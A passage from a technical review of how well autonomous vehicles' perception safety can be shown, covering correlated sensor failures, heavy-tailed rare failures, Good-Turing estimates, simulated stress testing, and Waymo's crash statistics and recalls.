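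The table uses the beta-binomial model to show how much the independence assumption matters for the six channels, if each misses 4 percent of obstacles and an obstacle appears every 12 hours.

| Correlation between channels | All six miss an obstacle | Time between missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 240 million | 2.9 billion hours |
| 0.034 | about 1 in 830,000 | about 10 million hours (the tolerable rate) |
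| 0.25, as between the toy sensors | 1 in 1,100 | 13,000 hours |
| 0.58, as between separately trained networks | 1 in 92 | 1,100 hours |
| 1 | 1 in 25 | 300 hours |

Six mediocre channels tolerate more correlation than Mobileye's three excellent subsystems, but still far less than Gottschalk and colleagues found. Pairwise correlations are also not enough to judge a six-channel system. Suppose the channels fail independently except on a few obstacles that no camera can distinguish from the background. If these make up more than 1 in 830,000 obstacles, the train exceeds the tolerable rate. At that share, the correlation between any two channels would be only 0.00003, too small for any realistic test of pairs to detect. Showing directly that such obstacles are rarer than this would take about 2.5 million different obstacles, or 3,400 years of driving for one train.

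The favourable result thus depends on several assumptions:

- Each channel misses no more than 4 percent of the obstacles on the actual line, although the figure comes from published results for other systems.
- Obstacles and degraded images occur no more than twice a day.
- At least one channel notices when fog, snow or a sandstorm has spoiled the image, and the train then stops. The paper expects cameras to recognize dense fog because successive images look identical, but thinner fog could hide a distant obstacle while the nearby track stays visible.
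- The neural network and the conventional software in each module fail independently.
- The three modules also fail independently of one another. The only basis for this is that they use different training and different software, and no test in the paper checks it.
- The software and hardware contain no systematic design faults, because their developers follow the strictest railway safety level.

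The assumptions that sensors fail independently are the weakest, and railway rules reflect this. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under UL 4600, which also allows a manufacturer to count failures from imperfect learning.

The train's design would not work unchanged in a car because of false alarms. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so their false alarms add up. If each channel raises one every 100 hours, the train stops unnecessarily about every 17 hours. On a railway, this mostly causes delays, because signals keep other trains at a distance. But a car that brakes hard on a busy road may cause a crash. Mobileye's 2017 design therefore requires two subsystems to agree on a danger, even though this raises the risk of missing a real one.

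## Failures of many rare kinds: the heavy-tailed distribution

A vehicle that cannot detect overturned trucks might meet one every 100 million kilometres. Once engineers know about this weakness, they can remove the whole risk by retraining the detector on pictures of overturned trucks. Another vehicle might fail just as often but for a different reason each time, missing first a tyre carcass, then a horse-drawn cart, then a person carrying a mirror. Fixing any one of these weaknesses leaves the vehicle's risk almost unchanged. Failures are heavy-tailed when they come in very many kinds, each very rare, that together make up a large share of the risk.

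Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, trace the problem to rare events in an environment with a great many variables. Rarity makes a test longer, and the many variables also make it less useful, because each rare failure can differ from the ones before it.

### Koopman's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind occurs about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only about 1 percent of them. Fixing those raises the average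 distance between surprises from 1 million to just 1.01 million miles.

A smaller example shows the same effect at distances that a test fleet can drive:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rate of each kind | Once per million km | Once per billion km |
| Failures in 10 million km | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen at least once | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
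| Distance between failures before any fix | 100,000 km | 100,000 km |
| Distance after engineers fix every kind seen | Practically unlimited | 101,000 km |

A kind of failure that occurs r times per kilometre stays unseen over a distance d with probability e^(−r × d). This probability is e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, for each kind in A and 99 percent for each kind in B, so the repairs remove only 1 percent of B's risk.

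Real systems probably have both common and rare kinds of failure. System C also has 10,000 kinds and one failure per 100,000 km, but its second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, its third most common is one-third as frequent, and so on. The table shows the share of the original failure rate that remains after engineers have fixed every kind seen.

| Distance driven | A | B | C |
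|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 0.005% | 99% | 64% |
| 100 million km | 0% | 90% | 41% |
| 1 billion km | 0% | 37% | 18% |
| 10 billion km | 0% | 0.005% | 2% |

Early progress on C could easily mislead its developers, because the first 10 million km remove over a third of its failures but the next 90 million remove less than another quarter. B's failure rate barely falls until the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. Halving it takes 693 million km and 5,000 failures, even if engineers fix each kind of failure the first time it occurs. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, and that vehicles must also be able to recognize a surprise.

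These calculations assume that every fix works. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is harder to remove from end-to-end systems, in which machine learning handles everything from sensor data to driving. Failures may also occur together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that weather, a public event or a particular place can trigger the same weakness in many vehicles before a fix is available.

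### The Good-Turing estimate

Engineers testing A and B would not know how many kinds each system has, and the failure counts would look the same. They could still distinguish the two by counting repeats. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

rate of failures of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / distance driven

A kind of failure with rate r occurs exactly once over a distance d with probability r × d × e^(−r × d). Dividing by d gives r × e^(−r × d), which is the kind's rate multiplied by its chance of being unseen. This is its average contribution to the rate of failures from unseen kinds. The same holds for every kind, so the estimate is right on average regardless of the number of kinds or their rates.

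After 10 million km, each of A's ten kinds has occurred about ten times. None has occurred exactly once, so the estimate for A is zero. B has about 99 kinds that have occurred once and usually at most one that has occurred twice. Its estimate is 99 failures per 10 million km, or one per 101,000 km, which is the rate that remains after all the repairs.

The estimate of zero for A still has a margin of error. By the zero-failure rule, the test supports a claim that A's failure rate after repairs is at most one per 3.3 million km, at 95 percent confidence.

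Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that test software with many generated inputs, and treats each new behaviour as a biologist would treat a new species. If no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an undiscovered error would count as a new species. Vehicle testers could count situations in the same way. If the vehicle reliably handles every kind of situation it has met, it cannot fail more often than it meets new kinds.

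Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends drawing on 40 years of work on estimating undiscovered software bugs, but warns that each model makes significant assumptions. The Good-Turing estimate needs test driving that resembles real use, software that stays the same during the count, and events that are independent of one another. If a power cut confuses 50 robotaxis in one evening, for example, counting 50 separate failures would hide the fact that their shared cause has occurred only once.

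The basic estimate also gives the same weight to a scraped mirror and a death. Testers can correct for this by counting only the harmful failures. If two of B's 99 unrepeated failures injured someone, the estimated rate of injuries from new kinds of failure is two per 10 million km. With such a small count, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 7 per 10 million km.

### When two failures are the same kind

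The estimate depends on how testers sort the failures. If they file all of B's failures under "unusual object not detected", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. If they sort A's failures by weather, colour and location, ten kinds can become 100, and the estimate suggests that the repairs achieved nothing.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this on recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. At each step, a larger share of the recordings fell into states with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95 percent fell into states with fewer than five examples.

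They found the same 95 percent in records of 275 hospital admissions and take this as a sign of a general problem. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures depend on how finely they divided the data. They also weighted each state by its observed frequency, so states that never occurred got zero weight. The 95 percent therefore measures how thinly the data cover states already seen, while the Good-Turing estimate concerns unseen states.

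For a safety argument, two failures should count as the same kind if one fix removes both. Developers can check this without naming any kinds. They repair the software using only the failures from the first half of a test, then replay recordings of the failures from the second half. After this repair, A should handle nearly all of the second-half failures and B almost none. The result applies only to the training method used, because a method that generalizes better removes more failures with each fix and so leaves fewer kinds.

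Engineers more often rely on expert judgement. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical test to find lidar scenes that a model of known conditions does not explain. Experts then look for a possible cause that those scenes have in common, add it to the model and run the test again.

### What a list of hazards leaves out

Dietterich (2024) describes conventional safety design as a closed-world method in which engineers define the task, list the known hazards and keep a margin of safety around each. But new things appear that nobody listed, such as the Onewheel, a one-wheeled, self-balancing electric board. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly criticize industry standards for emphasizing specifically identified hazards.

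This emphasis would be badly wrong for system B. After 10 million km, its hazard list has about 100 entries, and the 9,900 kinds not on the list carry 99 times as much risk. A safety case that added up the listed hazards after repair would give a total near zero, even though practically all of the vehicle's risk would be in the residual that Salay and colleagues left blank in ISCaP.

Better analysis of the known hazards cannot make up for this. Suppose engineers prove that all listed hazards together cause at most one failure in 100 million km, and a 10 million km test produces no failures from unlisted hazards. At 95 percent confidence, the test shows only that unlisted hazards cause at most one failure in 3.3 million km, which is 30 times the limit for the listed hazards. Eliminating every listed hazard would therefore hardly change the failure rate that can be claimed for the whole vehicle.

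Some researchers therefore try to show that a list is complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the coupon-collector test to traffic scenarios. Gleirscher and colleagues had proposed the test for obstacles. It covers only categories above a chosen frequency, and rarer ones can still add up to a large risk. Testers would need about 5 million km with A and 12 billion km with B to be 95 percent confident of having seen every kind. Both figures assume a fixed number of kinds, but Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) say in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that testers can always find a new type of scenario.

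ISO 21448 does cover scenarios missing from manufacturers' lists. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests to find unknown scenarios, and it requires monitoring after release, which can include checking whether the earlier estimate of residual risk was accurate. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that a developer facing a heavy tail could afford to find enough unknown hazards before release. In one of their examples, a developer has recorded 100 million miles of driving. Those recordings would miss about 37 percent of the kinds of hazard that occur, on average, once in 100 million miles.

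Their alternative is to release a vehicle when testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, then reduce the uncertainty by investigating near misses and other warning signs. They say future updates do not excuse low initial standards. They are candid about the missing evidence, but their approach shares a weakness with extreme value analysis, because some kinds of failure produce no near misses before a crash.

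### Is driving heavy-tailed?

These examples show what effects a heavy tail would have, but they don't establish that driving has one. Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

The main argument for a heavy tail is the number of ways objects can combine. Koopman compares two scenes made of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set contains all three objects, but it may not contain both combinations.

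*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on an online forum, calculates that if a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, different places for problems. This counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. But it is only an assumption that many of these groups fail in distinct ways.

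People in the industry describe the same difficulty. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). Koopman argues that companies have in effect conceded the point by employing remote assistants to help when a vehicle's confidence is low. This depends on the vehicle recognizing that it needs help, and a detector that misses an object without registering any uncertainty does not trigger a request.

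Construction zones are the best-documented difficulty for commercial vehicles. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) calls them a persistent failure mode "even in 2026", partly because a closed lane often requires a car to cross into another lane or take an unusual path. Ghosh and colleagues turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into simulated work zones and tested five planners on 2,201 of them, selected so that the human driver's recorded route always scored above 90 out of 100. When the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths, the best planner scored 57.5 and the worst 17.7.

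The planners in this test were research software, and the simulation gave them the position of every object. The results therefore concern planning and would probably be worse with a real detector. Detectors can also have trouble in work zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction.

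But work zones are weak evidence for a tail of unknown kinds, because developers have known about them for years and can find them in any large city. They are one common kind that developers have not fixed yet if training on some layouts teaches a vehicle to handle the rest, but thousands of rare kinds if every layout needs its own training. School buses are more clearly a known problem, and the reported attempt to fix it failed. That suggests the difficulty is in repairing failures, which would also affect system A.

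Koopman's 2026 essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and it classes any mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case. Under this definition, a vehicle that repeatedly failed at ordinary junctions would also have an edge-case problem, so a large number of edge cases is not evidence that failures come in many rare kinds.

The argument against a heavy tail is that a general rule can cover many rare kinds of object. One reply in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* notes that people can fall back on "don't hit things", which doesn't require reliable classification. A car that detects solid objects of every sort can treat a tyre carcass, a rock and a disco ball as the same kind. The work-zone simulations offer some support for this, because the rule-based planner and a hybrid with a rule-based safety mechanism did much better than the purely learned planners.

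General rules do not help if the detector reports nothing, and a rule to avoid obstacles does not enable a car to understand a worker's sign. Koopman once slowed down because it looked odd to see a person beside the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of it. The dog was straining against a cable leash too thin to see. Slowing down for anything odd would cover many rare kinds of failure at once, but Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in such situations.

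General obstacle detection probably removes a large part of the tail but leaves situations that depend on meaning and context. The risk from those situations has to be measured. A log of failures from one software version, with a count of those that occurred only once, would be a direct test, but none of these works includes such a log.

### Searching for rare failures

Developers can search for failures in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on a commercial truck's planner. The researchers come from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, an automated-trucking company that supported the work.

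In the simulation, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At each moment, the software shifts the position the truck perceives for that vehicle by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the shifts. Each run without a collision reduces the program's reward, and the reduction is larger the farther apart the vehicles stay. The reward is also higher for likely shifts than for unlikely ones, which should steer the program towards plausible failures.

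Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) uses the kind of generative model that produces images. The model generates whole sequences of position errors, and the researchers retrain it on the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together. Repeating this gradually shifts the model towards errors that cause collisions.

The researchers trained each method for 1,000 runs and then evaluated it:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
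|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

Random errors made a simple textbook driving model collide in 40.1 percent of runs, so the commercial planner was far more robust. But both searches found collisions that 26 hours of random simulation had not. Four of the nine collisions that DiFS found were unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough. The other five were planner failures that developers can investigate.

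AST found many more collisions than DiFS, but they were much less plausible. The gap in average log-probability is about 1,380, which, for sequences of equal length, makes a typical AST sequence about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than a typical DiFS one. AST also tended to repeat one pattern and added position errors that the collision did not need. The failures DiFS found were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random errors.

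Warner and colleagues sorted the AST failures into three groups using principal component analysis, which describes many sequences by the few patterns in which they differ most. They rebuilt a typical error sequence from each group, and each one again caused collisions in every scenario tested. Replaying a group's sequence after a fix could show whether the fix removes the whole group.

### From a found failure to a rate

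AST's 94.6 percent describes a program that was trying to cause collisions. To convert such results into a rate, researchers use importance sampling, the same correction that testers can apply to chosen routes:

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x), over the runs that end in a collision

n is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the error sequence x in real driving, and q(x) is its probability in the search. If 30 percent of runs end in a collision and the search produces those sequences 300,000 times as often as real driving, the failure probability is 0.3 / 300,000, or one in a million.

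The ideal search would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Building it requires knowing how likely the system is to fail from every state, which is close to what the test is meant to measure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) approximates those probabilities by splitting a traffic scene into simpler parts.

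Weighting cannot correct for failures that the search never produces. If two unrelated error patterns each cause a collision once in a million runs and the search finds only one of them, the estimate will be half the true value. More runs of the same search would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. AST's tendency to repeat one pattern is therefore a serious problem when estimating a rate, though it is tolerable when looking for a bug.

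Warner and colleagues do not calculate a weighted rate. None of their 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, so at 95 percent confidence the truck collides in fewer than 0.15 percent of such cut-ins under the assumed errors. At one cut-in an hour, that limit would still allow a collision as often as every 670 hours or so.

The assumed errors are a further obstacle. Warner and colleagues chose them as an upper limit instead of measuring them on a real sensor, and argue that a truck whose sensors stay within that limit should be at least as safe as in the simulation. But they calculate probabilities as if the errors at successive moments were independent. Under that assumption, an error of more than one standard deviation to the left has a 16 percent chance at each moment, and 20 in a row have a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A sensor knocked out of alignment could produce the same sequence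 on every trip.

The truck also always detects the other vehicle, so no run could reveal a trailer that the detector never finds. This search explores unlikely combinations of an error the researchers had already thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a wider search. One language model invents scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second criticizes them, and a simulator runs the improved versions. The results guide the next round, which either varies the most revealing scenarios or tries something new.

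Such a model may well suggest a mattress on an unlit slip road before the engineers think of it, but it provides no measurement of how often vehicles encounter one. Measuring the rate of a kind of failure that occurs once in a billion kilometres would take billions of kilometres of driving. The combined rate of all unseen kinds is far easier to estimate. For system B, 10 million km of driving and a count of the kinds of failure that occurred exactly once were enough.

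## What crash records of driverless fleets show about perception

The most direct way to support a vehicle-level claim is to let a fleet drive and count its crashes. This method needs only the number of crashes, the miles driven and a human crash rate for comparison. It does not require knowing how missed detections cluster or whether two sensors fail together, because the crash count already includes the effects of both.

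### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes every crash in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit and anyone involved was injured, whoever was at fault.

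| Crash category | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

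The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from these counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and assume that the human benchmark has no error. They therefore account for chance variation in the counts but not for a poorly chosen benchmark.

At 25 mph, the speed that Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, driving 271.3 million miles takes about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time amount to one per 3.6 million hours, or one per 1.2 million at the pessimistic end of the interval. Both lie within the one to ten million hours that Oboril and colleagues want between severe collisions, although they define severity by impact speed and were considering motorways. Perception errors cannot have caused more serious crashes than the fleet had in total, so the record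 also limits how much harm they did, and no calculation from detector tests has come close to supporting such a limit.

### Objections to the comparison

Human crash rates vary so much from place to place that a poorly matched benchmark could by itself produce a large apparent reduction in crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company calculates it from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this could bias the result in either direction, depending on when robotaxis are busy. The choice of benchmark cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's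 injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 66 percent below even the human rate in Phoenix.

Another objection concerns crashes that human drivers never report. Based on a national estimate, Waymo assumes that police records omit 32 percent of injury crashes, and it raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not make this correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

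Robotaxis also drive empty between customers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed the crash reports that all operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. Among the driverless cars' more severe crashes, 44 percent injured someone if the car had passengers and 14 percent if it was empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. That is a good answer, but it does not correct the injury figure. Jang's percentages suggest that Waymo's cars would have had about 56 percent more injury crashes if they had always carried passengers, which would lower the reduction to 72 percent. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 59 percent. The uncertainty from such choices is much wider than the statistical interval of 79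 to 85 percent, but even the least favourable combination still shows a reduction.

Waymo's authorship is less of a concern because the company publishes the crash identifiers and mileage that outsiders need to repeat the analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

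That result depends on judgement too. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind it as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. The researchers judged 22 percent of the reports they examined to be serious enough to count. Jang used a language model to apply a similar written rule and got 27 percent, which would reduce the difference from 68 to about 61 percent if it applied equally to Waymo's crashes. The IIHS study found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's own analysis shows its largest reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different years, but single-city figures deserve less trust than the total.

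The average human driver is an easy benchmark because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers only. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study over 25.3 million miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than against drivers of the newest cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re took part in that study.

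### Why the evidence on deaths is weaker

NHTSA's estimate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would therefore cause

271.3 million × 1.10 / 100 million ≈ 3 deaths

The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. It also divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while the robotaxi rate includes every crash involving a robotaxi, even if a second vehicle was involved. Waymo puts the average at 1.8 vehicles per reported crash. If that average also held for fatal crashes, the expected number would be about five.

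Waymo does not report deaths separately and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with "serious injury or worse" include any fatal ones, so the analysis contains between zero and three fatal crashes, unless a police report was still missing. With three fatal crashes expected, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 5 percent of the time and at most one about 20 percent of the time, so even zero fatal crashes would barely pass a test at 95 percent confidence. For injuries, more than 1,000 crashes were expected and 183 occurred, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

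More driving will help show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Suppose they cause 80 percent fewer. A test over 570 million miles that allows up to two deaths would then have an 87 percent chance of showing that their death rate is below the human rate. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 570 million around the end of 2027.

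Waymo also cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash that the replaced driver had started, and 82 percent of those in which that driver had only reacted. This is useful evidence about speeding and drunk driving. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it excludes those that only an automated vehicle would cause, such as driving at full speed into an object it never detects.

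### Other fleets

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most other operators. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Of the crashes in the IIHS study that would normally be reported to police, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies. These counts include supervised test driving, and without mileage they don't show which fleet is safest.

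Jang avoids the problem by comparing the types of crashes the fleets have rather than the number. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, whereas human drivers do both equally often. Without Waymo, the ratio was one to seven, but the interval ran from zero to almost one to two, so the other fleets have had too few crashes to support a firm conclusion.

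Tow counts in the reports can also make damage to the robotaxis look worse than it was. Operators had only their own vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang explains that companies collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor.

### Versions, places and causes

Waymo's 82 percent is an average over every software version since driverless service began. If one release doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed in use for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent. Waymo argues that recent miles carry most of the weight and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both points are correct, and they mean that the record provides little evidence about the version now on the road. Versions differ in ways that matter for safety.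 NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed in May 2025, covers 1,212 vehicles with software that predates a November 2024 release.

The crash record also applies only to the places where the cars have driven. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison covers only surface streets because the fleet has driven too little on freeways. Driving in a new city or through a first snowy winter therefore requires other evidence of safety in advance. Waymo says that it uses its safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and crash statistics to check that decision afterwards.

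The largest gap in the crash records, for judging perception, is that they do not give the cause of each crash. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. If Jang's ratio of one to eight applies to them, Waymo's car was the rear car in about ten, and a missed or late detection of the vehicle ahead could explain at most those. In the other 78 or so, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Many of those drivers were probably inattentive, but needless braking for a phantom object would also produce this kind of crash. Jang sees no sign of such an effect, since the automated cars were standing still in 52 percent of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65 percent. This comparison does not rule out phantom braking, because a car that brakes for a phantom object may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

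The written accounts in the reports reveal little about perception errors, because the operators write them. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model given only the written accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in seven. At least 18 percent of the accounts of crashes with a deployed airbag do not mention the airbag. The accounts are even less likely to mention a perception error, such as detecting a cyclist a second late.

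### Recalls beside a good average

Waymo's recalls show weaknesses that the crash rate does not. They concern the school-bus defect (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)), flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two more from November.

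| Recall | What the cars did | Did perception fail? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Probably not, since they had reacted to the bus |
| May 2026 | Slowed for deep water on a faster road but did not stop | No, the car had detected the water |
| July 2026 | Drove past closure signs and between cones into freeway construction zones | In some cases, by failing to recognize the zone |
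| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Collided after following an officer's directions, when something briefly hid the officer | Possibly |

Only some of these failures involve perception, so the assumption that planning contributes almost nothing to the risk looks doubtful for a mature system. The last case resembles the Tempe crash, where the software also lost information it already had, but the published description is too short to show whether the fault lay in the tracker or the planner.

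Waymo's updates did not always prevent further incidents. The company said it had updated all affected cars to handle school buses by November 2025, but Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the known incidents happened after that. All its driverless cars had the construction-zone update by 29 June 2026, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight new incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

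None of these 11 incidents caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics, which exclude freeways anyway. They could still be dangerous. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so if one in 100 seriously injured a road worker, there would be one such injury a year. At 200 million miles a year, human drivers would have about 43 serious-injury crashes and Waymo about two. One more such crash for Waymo would only lower its reduction relative to human drivers from 95 to about 92 percent, even though road workers would bear all the added risk.

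### Checking predictions against fleet data

Fleet data could also test the chain of calculations from missed frames to crashes. Before releasing a version, the developer would write down how often it expects each step in the chain to occur, then compare those predictions with the fleet's records. The early steps happen far more often than crashes, so an error would show up in them much sooner. The numbers below are invented examples for 11 million hours of driving.

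| Event | Predicted rate | Predicted number | Observed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection of an object in the car's path | 1 in 1,000 hours | 11,000 | 11,200 |
| Hard braking after a late detection | 1 in 20,000 hours | 550 | 530 |
| Contact with an object detected late or never | 1 in 2 million hours | 5.5 | 25 |

Here the first two predictions hold, but there are far too many contacts to be due to chance. Either hard braking fails more often than the developer assumed, or the cars are hitting objects they never detected. The developer could soon find out which by reviewing the recordings of 25 contacts. If the developer had checked only the number of late detections, the calculation would have looked very accurate.

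Offline software can find late detections without human labellers by tracking objects backwards in time. If the detector never finds an object, the developer learns of it only through contact with the vehicle, a second sensor channel or a complaint.

The prediction must include a best estimate as well as an upper bound. Salay and colleagues' bound of one crash in 126 hours would allow about 86,000 crashes in 11 million hours. A real fleet would have far fewer crashes than that even if several of the assumptions behind the bound were badly wrong, so comparing its crash record with the bound would barely test them.

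Waymo's published analysis compares its cars with human drivers. Neither it, the IIHS study nor Jang's compares crash records with a rate predicted from perception tests. Waymo does publish one figure that could help test the last step, from collision to injury. In 41 percent of its reported collisions between vehicles or with fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. If researchers had the speed changes and injuries for all of Waymo's collisions, they could check whether the injury curves from crashes of human-driven cars also hold for robotaxis.

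## Why top-level risk numbers stayed weakly supported

Few published safety cases calculate how often a vehicle will crash because of perception errors. Some give a crash rate and a detector score without connecting them, and others give no rates. BMW has published a method for the whole calculation but illustrates it with invented numbers.

### Numbers in published safety cases

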